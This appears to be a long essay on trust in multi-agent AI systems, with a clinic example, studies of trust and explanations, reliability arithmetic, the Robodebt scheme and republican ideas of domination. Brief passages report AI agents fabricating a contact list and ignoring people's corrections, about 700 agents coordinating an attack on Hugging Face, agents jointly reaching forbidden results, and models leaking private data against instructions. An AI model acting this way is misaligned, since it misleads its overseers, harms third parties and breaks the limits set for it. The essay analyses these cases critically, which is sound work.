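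*System Wide Trust*, by Mehta and Rice, extended the oxygen-mask scenario to people. It asked 392 participants from the United States and India to rate their trust in four other devices on the aircraft, and then in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. In both countries, the oxygen-mask failure lowered trust in the people as well as the devices, and Americans gave more extreme ratings. In a statistical analysis, emotion appeared to account for part of the effect.

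Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to assume that the failed device has anything to do with the others. That seems too harsh. The passengers had no record of how the other devices performed, but they knew that one airline maintained them all. A failed mask system is some evidence about the maintenance manager's work, and therefore about the landing gear, but very little evidence about the flight attendants. The gauge experiments are better evidence that people generalize from one device to others by mistake, since participants could learn how well each aid performed. The scenario studies also measured what people said about an imaginary flight, and people may act differently after a real one.

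### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the parts of a system by giving each one its own voice. Their 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave it to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, and the assistant admitted each failure.

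The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage. The researchers also recorded how often they used it:

| Assistants and room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

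With four voices, trust fell only in the living room, as component-specific trust predicts. With one voice, trust fell in the living room but rose in the three rooms that still worked. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust because one part's failure affected how people saw the others. But the theory of system-wide trust predicts that a failure will lower trust in the other parts, and here it seemed to make them look better by comparison.

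The researchers also consider whether students with one voice were calibrating their trust, or adjusting it to match how reliable each part was. The three good rooms never made a mistake, so these students' rating of 65 was more accurate than the 42 given by students with four voices. The researchers argue against this explanation because trust in the good rooms changed while the rooms' reliability did not. But the students also had four times as many rounds to watch the good rooms work in the second stage. A comparison group in which nothing failed would have helped to settle the question.

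Students' use of the assistants did not clearly follow the same pattern as their trust. Across both groups, students used the living-room assistant less and the others more after the failures began, and the number of voices made no statistically significant difference. But the averages resemble the trust ratings, as use of the other assistants rose by about half with one voice and hardly changed with four. Behaviour varied so much between students that the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. The students also had little reason to depend on any assistant, because they found the task easy, had no time limit and lost nothing by failing.

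Separate voices would be a questionable feature for the clinic to copy. If all three of its agents ran on the same underlying model, a fault in one might be strong evidence of faults in the others, but giving each agent its own name and voice could persuade patients that their faults were unrelated.

### When a person makes the mistake

In a mixed system, a person is often the part that fails. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician worked alone, asked an AI system for help, or had an AI system check the scan automatically. In half the videos, the technician made an error and corrected it with guidance from the AI system or, when working alone, from reference material. Every scan eventually succeeded. The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people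 in a similar study of academic advisers.

In both studies, the human expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings people gave the expert, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the expert again. The mistakes had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI system, and Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on trust in the human and AI system as a team.

This looks like component-specific trust, but the test was not a demanding one because the AI system never failed. Participants saw it give the right correction, so they had no reason to trust it less and perhaps some reason to trust it more. The studies did not cover the opposite case, in which the AI system makes the mistake and a person catches it. Mehta and Rice's scenario comes closer to that case, and in it a machine's failure lowered trust in people. The two findings need not conflict, because Kim and colleagues'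 participants could watch each party at work, while the passengers in Mehta and Rice's scenario could not watch the pilot.

In the medical study, people also thought the technician was more expert when the AI system checked the scan automatically than when the technician asked for its help. A nurse who wants to look competent might therefore avoid asking for a second opinion, even when a patient needs one.

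### Trust between AI agents

Agents that work together also have to decide how much to check one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this by how much an agent spends on checking. In the paper's survival game, a team of four agents escapes only if one of them volunteers a correct four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can see which agents have endorsed an answer to the other parts, but not the answers themselves. It can spend one coin to inspect another part and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

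The same language model played three of the agents, and a script played the fourth, so Chen could control when the fourth was wrong. She compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. Trust here means checking less than that version does, regardless of anything the model may feel or believe.

When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini cut back a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, at nearly six checks a game.

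Chen then made the teammate fail once, in the first game. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that teammate, compared with 7% for its forgetful version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled it out. The two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, spread their checks about evenly across the four parts. Chen describes this as re-checking the whole team, which would be a machine version of system-wide trust. That description fits Opus, which checked more than it did with a flawless teammate, but not Sonnet, which made almost the same number of checks in both cases (2.19 and 2.20 a game). After two failures in a row, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at the teammate that had failed.

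The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, even though the later of those two failures was more recent. Chen suggests that two failures in a row look like a pattern of unreliability. An agent that works this way could be slow to suspect a colleague that makes a serious mistake every few weeks.

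Models that learned to trust generally did better in the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost in every scenario where the teammate failed. Almost all of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. But the game is designed to penalize delay, whereas a clinic might reasonably have its scheduling agent query ten harmless urgency ratings to catch one dangerous one. Chen accepts that the scores depend on the game's rewards and applies her findings only to the model releases she tested. Each result also comes from a few runs, ten for most schedules with failures and five for the flawless teammate.

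### Stated trust and calibrated trust

Designers often add features to an AI system to increase trust in it. The extra trust is justified only if the feature helps people rely on the system when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong, and a questionnaire cannot show whether it does.

Suppose the triage agent rates 200 messages and gets 180 right. Without explanations, the nurse accepts 144 of the correct ratings (80%) and 6 of the wrong ones (30%). The supplier then adds a fluent explanation to each rating, and she accepts 171 of the correct ratings (95%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%). She would probably report more trust in the agent, and usage figures would also show an increase, since she now accepts 187 ratings instead of 150. She makes 27 fewer unnecessary checks but accepts ten more wrong ratings.

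A better explanation might lead her to accept 171 correct ratings and only two wrong ones. That would also raise her trust, and a survey might not show the difference between the two explanations.

### Do explanations help people judge an AI system?

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, measured how much people said they trusted AI systems. Participants reviewed loan applications with two systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Some saw no explanations, and others saw a list of the most important factors, a more detailed account, or an interactive explanation they could question. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with the interactive one. Participants also accepted the less accurate system more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning.

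With only 15 participants across the four conditions, the averages could easily be due to chance. If the finding about the worse system is right, it should worry designers, because it would mean that an explanation can increase people's trust in a system that is wrong a third of the time without giving them better grounds for that trust. A loan applicant may still reasonably value a decision she can understand and contest.

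*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions instead. In its trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In the bonus rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. This showed whether the advice had improved the team's answer or made it worse.

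The players handled the advice well, passing up correct advice in 3.9% of opportunities and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% as the rounds went on. They were much worse at correcting a wrong answer when one of the two AI teammates agreed with it, failing to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, the confidence scores were barely better than chance at showing who was right.

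Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often, the kind of benefit that Sunny's questionnaire could not detect. However, each AI system wrote its own explanations and the researchers did not assign them at random, so those that cited clues may also have come from better systems. Features that had little to do with accuracy, such as quotations and surface similarity to the question, also swayed players. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was correct. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on meal choices and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues on reviewing an agent's answers also give reason to doubt that showing people more about an answer is enough to help them reject wrong ones.

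The trivia players also learned from watching the systems perform. In the other rounds, AI teammates could answer on their own, and a team could mute one for the rest of the game. After the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although 73% of the decisions came later than they should have. Trust can evidently be more specific than trust in one component, because a muted system still gave advice in the bonus rounds, so a team could distrust its timing and still use its knowledge.

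Explanations seem most likely to build justified trust when they give people something to check. For the patient whose chest felt "a bit odd", the label "routine medication query" would give the nurse nothing to check. A note that quoted the patient and mentioned that she had recently started new tablets would give the nurse a chance to disagree. Since quotations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, the clinic would need to test the notes before relying on them. It could take a few hundred old messages whose urgency two doctors had already agreed on, show the nurses notes for a random half, and count how many correct ratings the nurses rejected and how many wrong ones they accepted in each half.

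## Can a system be trustworthy because each of its parts is?

Patients may judge the clinic's agents together or one at a time, but neither habit shows how far the clinic deserves their trust. Trustworthiness often doesn't pass from parts to the whole the way being made of steel passes from a bridge's parts to the bridge. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the triage, scheduling and letter agents, and all three pass. Those results alone wouldn't be enough for the manager to tell patients that the clinic's system is trustworthy, although testing the parts is still worth doing.

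### Certifying features or judging the arrangement

Many regulators, standards bodies and companies treat trustworthiness as a set of features. They test an AI system for qualities such as accuracy, transparency and security, and certify it if it passes. Amugongo and colleagues, who criticise this approach, list among its tools fairness metrics, certification schemes and "model cards", which state a model's purpose and limits. Researchers study some features more than others. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that transparency came up in 21, security in four and reliability in three.

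Certifying features has practical advantages. A laboratory can run the same messages through two triage agents and report which one misses fewer infections. If an agent later falls short of its certificate, everyone knows which company has to fix it. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) compares this kind of documentation with the standards for computer chips, from which the builder of a larger machine can learn what each chip will do. More reliable agents also tend to improve the whole system, because they pass on fewer errors.

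The other view is that trustworthiness belongs to the whole system, including the staff, the rules and whoever answers for errors. Knowles and Richards take this view, though they also value documentation. They point out that a biased component may do no harm if a person corrects for the bias, and that a system may be untrustworthy even when one of its components works perfectly.

V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of an agent that writes a fix for a program. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, its correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most. If the agent installs it without review, the damage a hidden fault could do becomes more important, because nobody will notice the fault until the program fails. The fix has the same features in both cases, so a list of them cannot show that one case calls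 for more evidence than the other.

Both sides think an agent's properties must be tested, but they disagree about whether such tests are enough. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu accepts the tests but also wants to know whether people have properly authorised the agent and can contest what it does.

### Five agents that are each right 98% of the time

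Suppose the clinic divides its handling of messages among five agents. One reads the message, and the others find the patient's record, rate the urgency, book a slot and write the reply. Each agent is right 98% of the time, and the patient gets the right result only if all five are right. If their errors are independent, so that one agent's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, the probability that the chain is right is

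0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

The chain is right about 90% of the time. In a week with 1,000 messages, each agent makes about 20 mistakes and about 96 patients get a wrong result.

The clinic then adds a reviewer, which could be a person or another agent, to check the finished work:

remaining failures = 9.6% × (1 − share caught)

A reviewer that catches 80% of the failures leaves about 2% of messages wrong, or 19 a week. A reviewer that shares the agents' blind spots and catches only 20% leaves about 8% wrong, or 77 a week. The two reviewers might still score the same in a laboratory test with a different mix of errors.

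These sums rest on assumptions, and changing them changes the result for the chain by very different amounts:

| What is true of the five agents | Messages handled correctly |
|---|---|
| All their errors fall on the same messages | 98% |
| Their errors are independent | 90.4% |
| No two errors fall on the same message | 90% |
| Errors are independent, but the last four agents are right only 95% of the time when they work from another agent's output | 80% |

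Independence matters far less for the chain than for the reviewer. As long as each agent really is right 98% of the time, the chain is right at least 90% of the time, and it does better if the agents share blind spots, because several errors then spoil the same message. The reviewer needs independence more because its only use is to catch the agents' errors.

The 98% is the weakest assumption. A laboratory usually tests an agent on clean input, but four of the five agents in the chain work from another agent's output. If that output is incomplete or oddly worded, their accuracy may drop, and no certificate for a single agent would show the drop.

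The calculations also assume that the reviewer corrects everything it catches and never rejects good work. If it rejected 5% of the correct results, it would send back another 45 messages a week. The calculations count every failure equally, though a misspelt name is less serious than a missed heart attack.

Stricter certification of each agent could make the chain more reliable. If each agent were right 99.8% of the time, the chain would be right 99% of the time, provided the agents do as well on one another's output as they did in the laboratory. Someone has to run the chain to find out whether they do.

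### The best parts and the wrong diagnosis

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone builds a system from the best available parts. They used the records of 2,400 hospital patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis or an inflammation of the pancreas, gallbladder or bowel. They divided diagnosis into choosing tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease.

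Eight language models each did all three tasks on half of the cases, and the researchers picked the best model for each task. They then tested the selected models together on the other half, alongside 25 other three-agent systems and the eight models working alone.

The combination named the right disease in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the best three-agent systems. It beat most of its 25 rivals at choosing tests and interpreting results, but only two at diagnosis. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made its diagnoses, had been right in 78% of the first half of the cases, when it did everything itself.

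Part of the ten-point gap comes from comparing the combination with one of the top performers among many systems. A certifier could also object that Bedi and colleagues chose the test-ordering model by a poor standard. They scored models on covering the recommended kinds of test with few tests in total, and this score was almost unrelated to diagnostic accuracy. A better measure might have produced a better system, but the researchers learned this measure was poor by running whole systems, which a certifier of parts hopes to avoid. The models are now old, and a real emergency department also sees patients who have none of these four diseases.

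### Failures between agents

Reid and colleagues argue that some failures in a multi-agent system cannot be explained as failures of individual agents. In one of their examples, a contractor asks an office assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the details that are usually true for staff, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Each step is reasonable given the information available, but nothing checks the ticket against what the contractor needs.

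Later agents often fail to repair errors made by earlier ones. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Shared weaknesses make checking less useful. Another team named Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a summary by Reid and colleagues. Some of this agreement may be chance if the questions had few possible answers, but it is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time if their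 errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they always make the same errors. Discussion between the agents can make this worse, because models tend to move towards the answer the others seem to favour.

Using models from different companies helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will be trustworthy. In 2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment that mixes models from several companies. One of them, which ran on OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Testing o3 alone might have revealed its tendency to invent things, but not how a file in a shared folder could lead a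 group of agents to believe something one of them had invented.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't start with a mistake. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together when neither could reach it alone. The smallest example involves three capabilities, two of which together provide the third. Suppose one of the clinic's agents can read symptoms filed under case numbers, and another can see which patient has which number. Neither can reveal who has which illness on its own, but they can together if they exchange messages. An examiner who checks each ability separately will miss this, because it takes both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents as programs that send each other numbers, and describes pairs that are safe alone on every input but unsafe together.

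These proofs show that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system, but they do not show how often this happens. Some properties do carry over from the agents to the system. For example, if no agent can spend more than £100 a day, three agents together cannot spend more than £300 a day.

Nobody could observe a coordinated attack by looking at a single agent. In July 2026, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in one against the AI company Hugging Face, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026).

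Testing the whole system becomes harder when its agents belong to different organisations. The clinic's manager can run her own three agents together and watch what happens. Reid and colleagues contrast this with agents that meet under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, and with agents that meet on the open internet under no common rules. The manager could see and control much less in a marketplace, and even less on the open internet. Her own system may also come to include outside agents without her noticing, because any patient who books through an AI agent adds one that the clinic has never tested.

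Private information is especially hard to protect in systems where people and AI agents work together. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and others in which models leaked private details in roughly 40% of their summaries of multi-party meetings, despite explicit instructions not to. One leak may be minor, but agents elsewhere can combine it with other leaks, and no single organisation would see the result.

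Most of this evidence comes from experiments, because few organisations yet connect several agents on purpose. It clearly shows that such failures can happen, but gives little indication of how common they will be in ordinary clinics and offices.

### Trusting whoever does the checking

A patient cannot run any of these tests. Knowles and Richards argue that she shouldn't have to, and that most research on trust in AI focuses on the wrong person. In the usual account, which comes from research on colleagues at work, a person forms a belief about someone's ability, goodwill and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of depending on them, and then acts. With AI, members of the public have trouble at every step. They lack the expertise to judge a system, and often don't know that they are dealing with one. They cannot weigh risks that they don't understand. They usually cannot refuse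 either, because a bank or a government office has already chosen for them.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can sensibly trust AI only "as an institution". By this they mean the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, not the companies that make it, so their view is close to Schneier's idea of social trust. People will have grounds for such trust if auditors agree on what counts as evidence, if companies that break the rules visibly suffer for it, and if someone has the power to withdraw a harmful system. Companies would write their documentation for expert auditors, whose past decisions would serve as precedents, as in court.

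They conclude that telling the public how an AI system works may reduce trust, because it suggests that people have to check the system for themselves. They would still let people challenge a system in court, but nobody would need to understand how it works to do so.

This argument is persuasive about a model's inner workings but less so about the reasons for a particular decision. The patient whose chest feels "a bit odd" knows more about her symptoms than any auditor. If she could see that the triage agent had treated her message as a routine question about tablets, she could correct the mistake the same day.

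Amugongo and colleagues think audits, like tests, are not enough. They describe trust as a moral relationship in which one person accepts being vulnerable to another and may expect honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect in return. Many people have little choice about the AI systems that affect them, so the weaker party takes the risk while the stronger party promises nothing. Amugongo and colleagues also think people may reasonably distrust a system that meets every formal standard if institutions have spied on or discriminated against them before.

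The clinic would act differently depending on which account it accepted. Knowles and Richards would want an outside auditor who could suspend the agents. Amugongo and colleagues would also want the clinic to keep consulting its patients. A national agency cannot have a personal relationship with millions of people, which is why Knowles and Richards turn to institutions. But an agency can still respond to people who object, and an Australian scheme shows how much harm it can do when it doesn't.

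### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It was far simpler than an AI agent. Its central method, income averaging, spread a person's annual income evenly across every fortnight of the year.

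Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden income and to owe the government money. The income figure and the division are both correct, so testing either one alone would have found no error.

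The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes a passage naming four watchdogs that failed to hinder the scheme, including the national ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions.

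The tribunal had ruled against the government in individual cases. According to the Canberra Times, the inquiry found that the department running the scheme felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and continued to average incomes. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, but the government never appealed. A commentary published by the University of Sydney (2023) adds that the government avoided a ruling in the first federal court challenge by cancelling the debt shortly before the hearing. It also cancelled the debt in the second case, but lost that case, which went ahead only because the government refused to pay interest on money it had already collected.

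Robodebt is evidence against basing institutional trust only on the existence of watchdogs. It supports the more demanding version that Knowles and Richards defend, in which watchdogs can enforce their decisions. People who certify features could fairly reply that lawfulness is a feature someone could have certified. The Commission expected a trustworthy automated system to be ethical and lawful, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports. But it also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation, so a certificate would have been reliable only to the extent that its issuer was independent.

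An AI agent could make a similar failure harder to find. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could see what was wrong with averaging, but an agent might treat people unfairly in a way that no written rule describes.

### Is "the system" too vague to test?

Someone who prefers to certify features may find talk of systems evasive, because nobody can test a whole system without knowing what it includes. The clinic's system might be its three agents, the agents and the staff, or all of these together with the supplier and the regulator. Vagueness also helps suppliers avoid blame. If a triage agent misses a heart attack, its supplier can say that the system failed, that the nurse should have noticed, and that everyone shares responsibility.

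The research partly supports this complaint. Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept, and 34 of the 43 papers they reviewed did not explicitly verify or validate it. But much of that research was about technical features, so a narrow subject does not ensure careful testing either.

Researchers can define where a system begins and ends. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, use the example of an orthopaedic clinic where software looks for small fractures in X-rays. Researchers would first list the people, the software and the rules, then choose which interactions matter, such as a doctor and a patient discussing an image, and when to study them. They could measure trust in each interaction and combine the results, but Benk and colleagues doubt that a single number for trust would help designers much, since nobody knows what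 the difference between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale means. It seems more useful to keep their list and measure how the system deals with errors.

**Error correction time** runs from the first good evidence of an error until it has been corrected for everyone affected. SBS's *'Crude and cruel'* reports the Commission's view that Robodebt's probable illegality was clear in 2017. The scheme continued until November 2019, so the government took at least nearly two years just to stop making the error. The clinic could record this time for every message its agents sort wrongly, and publish the longest and typical times. Staff could make the figures look better by recording errors late, so an outsider should sometimes plant errors and time the response. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend testing the agents by feeding corrupted results into the system and seeing whether it contains the fault,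 amplifies it or recovers.

The success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of its wrong decisions the clinic puts right. Suppose the clinic's agents make 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them are wrong. If ten patients appeal and eight win, the success rate is 80%, but the clinic has corrected only 8% of its wrong decisions. If it makes appeals easier, 200 patients might appeal and 70 win. The success rate would fall to 35%, but the clinic would have corrected 70% of its wrong decisions. To know this share, the clinic would have to estimate how many decisions were wrong, for example by asking doctors to recheck a random sample. It should also count how many successful appeals led it to change a rule or look for similar cases, because Robodebt continued even when individuals won.

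**Traceable responsibility** means that an outsider can find out which agents contributed to a past decision, who authorised them and who has to put it right. The clinic could give an auditor 50 random decisions and a day to trace them, then report the share she traced. Reid and colleagues explain why she might fail. The records may be incomplete, or too scattered for her to identify the decisive step. Several people's agents may share one login. Sometimes there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The clinic can prepare for that by deciding in advance who will answer for the result, whichever agent contributed most.

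The makers of the parts remain responsible for them even when someone is responsible for the whole system. If a supplier certifies its triage agent as 99.9% accurate and the agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 messages, the supplier has broken its promise whether or not the nurse noticed them. According to SBS, the Robodebt inquiry found failures across several institutions and still recommended civil and criminal charges against individuals.

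No one has yet agreed what score on these measures would be good enough, and an emergency clinic would need to correct errors faster than one for routine check-ups. The measures also depend on somebody noticing that a decision was made. A patient who never learns that an agent chose to make her wait nine days will not appeal, so nobody will time how long the clinic takes to correct the error.

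## When does an AI system's influence amount to domination?

Suppose that for two years a clinic's scheduling agent has given a receptionist every day off she asked for. She can't see how it ranks requests, the manager approves whatever it proposes, and no other employer nearby would suit her. On one familiar view, freedom as non-interference, she is free because nobody has obstructed her.

Republican political philosophers disagree. They hold that the receptionist is free only if nobody has unchecked power to obstruct her. Philip Pettit, who has defended this view since the 1990s, calls it freedom as non-domination. The name "republican" refers to the Roman republic, whose citizens contrasted a free person with a slave, who was subject to a master's will.

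### The master who never gives an order

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, introduces the idea of domination with a slave whose kindly master never interferes in his life. The slave has all the freedom that non-interference can offer, but he can do as he likes only while the master allows it, and he will probably avoid anything that might change the master's mind. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, give a similar example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, but her vote still depends on his goodwill. As Rubel, Castro and Pham explain, Pettit holds that a person is free only if she would remain free from interference even if others became hostile.

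In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates another person's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates the person if the choice is one of the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, associating with others and moving house.

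For Pettit, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. They don't need protection against trivial penalties, and social norms sometimes restrain powerful people well enough without a law.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that other people could always band together against someone, so on Pettit's view nobody could escape domination. Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what might happen if a new agent formed. The supplier of the scheduling agent can already change how it ranks the receptionist's requests, which is domination if nobody can check that power. A ruthless company might buy the supplier next year, but that is only a possibility of domination, and the receptionist should worry about it in proportion to its likelihood. The distinction is sound,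 though it is less clear for software, because a supplier may be able to add a power it lacks today in an afternoon.

Defenders of non-interference could also say that a kindly master is bad only because he might turn cruel, so if that risk is negligible, the slave has lost almost nothing. Pettit thinks that living under someone's power is objectionable in itself, however unlikely they are to use it. No experiment could settle this disagreement, but it affects what counts as a good defence of an AI system. Two years of fair schedules are evidence that the risk is low, but they don't show that anyone could stop the supplier from treating the receptionist unfairly.

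### Which change would free the receptionist?

Hamilton quotes three conditions for domination that Pettit set out in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

The scheduling agent clearly has the capacity to interfere. It could refuse the receptionist a Friday off, count every request against her when it allocates holidays, or tell her that nobody can cover for her when somebody can. Its good behaviour so far doesn't reduce this capacity.

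The choices are also important enough to involve a basic liberty, because her shifts determine when she sees her children and whether she can take her father to hospital. An agent that only assigned parking spaces would hardly threaten such a liberty.

The rules matter most for the condition about acting at will and with impunity. The supplier can change the ranking for any reason, and nobody can make it explain or reverse the change. Being unable to leave, which is not on Pettit's list, makes the other conditions worse, because people would have little reason to fear a power they could easily escape.

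| Change in the rules | Effect | Does anyone still dominate her? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier promises to treat staff fairly | Nobody can enforce the promise | Yes |
| The clinic publishes the ranking rule | She can see the power but not resist it | Yes, but no longer covertly |
| Staff can comment on the rule | The manager may ignore them | Yes |
| The manager can overrule any shift | Control passes from the supplier to the manager | Yes, the manager |
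| Other clinics offer her similar jobs | Leaving costs her less | Less than before |
| She can demand reasons and appeal to an independent person, who can bind the clinic and the supplier | Nobody can interfere at will or with impunity | No, if appeals are quick, cheap and safe |

Only the right of appeal ends the domination, even though the agent can still interfere and the receptionist's shifts may not improve. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck" test for decisions by the state, such as building a prison near someone's home. The test asks whether people who dislike a decision have good reason to think it was just bad luck and not necessarily the result of ill will. If the receptionist has to work on Christmas Day because she lost a draw that included everyone, the clinic passes. She might therefore be freer than before even if she gets fewer of the days off she wants.

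Consultation leaves developers in control if they can choose whether to consult people, even though it looks like shared control. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, likens such developers to a benevolent dictator, who treats his subjects well only while he wishes to. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, gives the example of Elon Musk, who asked Twitter's users whether he should step down as its head two months after buying the company in October 2022, and promised to abide by the result. Of more than 17 million votes, 57.5% were for "yes", and he gave up the post a few months later. But he still owned the company, and users had a vote only because he chose to give them one.

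### The case that AI already dominates people

Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising already dominate people in two ways. First, they can shape what individuals do and think for the benefit of the companies that run them, while users have almost no power over those companies. Second, they give executives and foreign groups a way to influence elections, and the companies are hard for governments to hold accountable because they operate in many countries and change their products quickly.

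One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him, much as someone with a bad-tempered partner might offer constant praise to keep the peace. But the inconvenience is small, and the advertiser isn't trying to spoil his proposal, whereas Pettit's 1996 account counted only more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices as interference. Hamilton's argument is much stronger where a company can deliberately change what millions of people see without having to explain itself to anyone.

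Maas extends the argument to AI in healthcare and public administration, where the systems may look harmless. She distinguishes the people who shape a system, by developing or deploying it, from those it affects. In her view, three conditions together let the shapers dominate the affected: the shapers make the important decisions, the systems are too opaque for anyone to assign responsibility easily, and wider social structures strengthen the shapers and make their decisions hard to contest. Her argument would apply to the clinic's triage agent even if the agent never tried to influence anyone. Patients depend on it for care, and neither they nor the staff can find out why it ranked one message below another.

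Maas's article *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025) draws a much broader conclusion, that AI dominates every citizen of a modern digital society. She argues that every citizen has basic liberties that increasingly depend on AI systems, and that nobody can hold these systems to account because regulation is ineffective.

This resembles the result that Kolodny considers absurd, but Pettit's reply to him would not refute it, because Maas is describing systems that exist. A better objection is that people depend on these systems to very different degrees. Someone with a private doctor and a lawyer can bypass a bad triage agent, while someone with neither may have to accept its decision. Pettit's view allows degrees of domination, so Maas could accept this and still say that nobody is wholly free. But her conclusion would then be little help in deciding which systems to deal with first.

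### Can rule by algorithm make people freer?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue almost the opposite. They think that governments can bring people closer to freedom and equality by using automated systems to remove the need for officials' discretion. Hamilton summarises three reasons they give:

- algorithms have no will or intentions, so they cannot dominate anyone
- officials no longer need to use discretion when they apply laws and policies
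- decisions no longer depend on an official's mood, hunger or pride

The argument is plausible for many ordinary encounters with officials. Before the clinic bought its agents, a receptionist could give a friend Tuesday's appointment and tell a patient she disliked that there was nothing until Friday. If software applied a published rule to everyone, she would lose this power. Patients would no longer have to win her favor, which is a kind of deference that republicans want to abolish.

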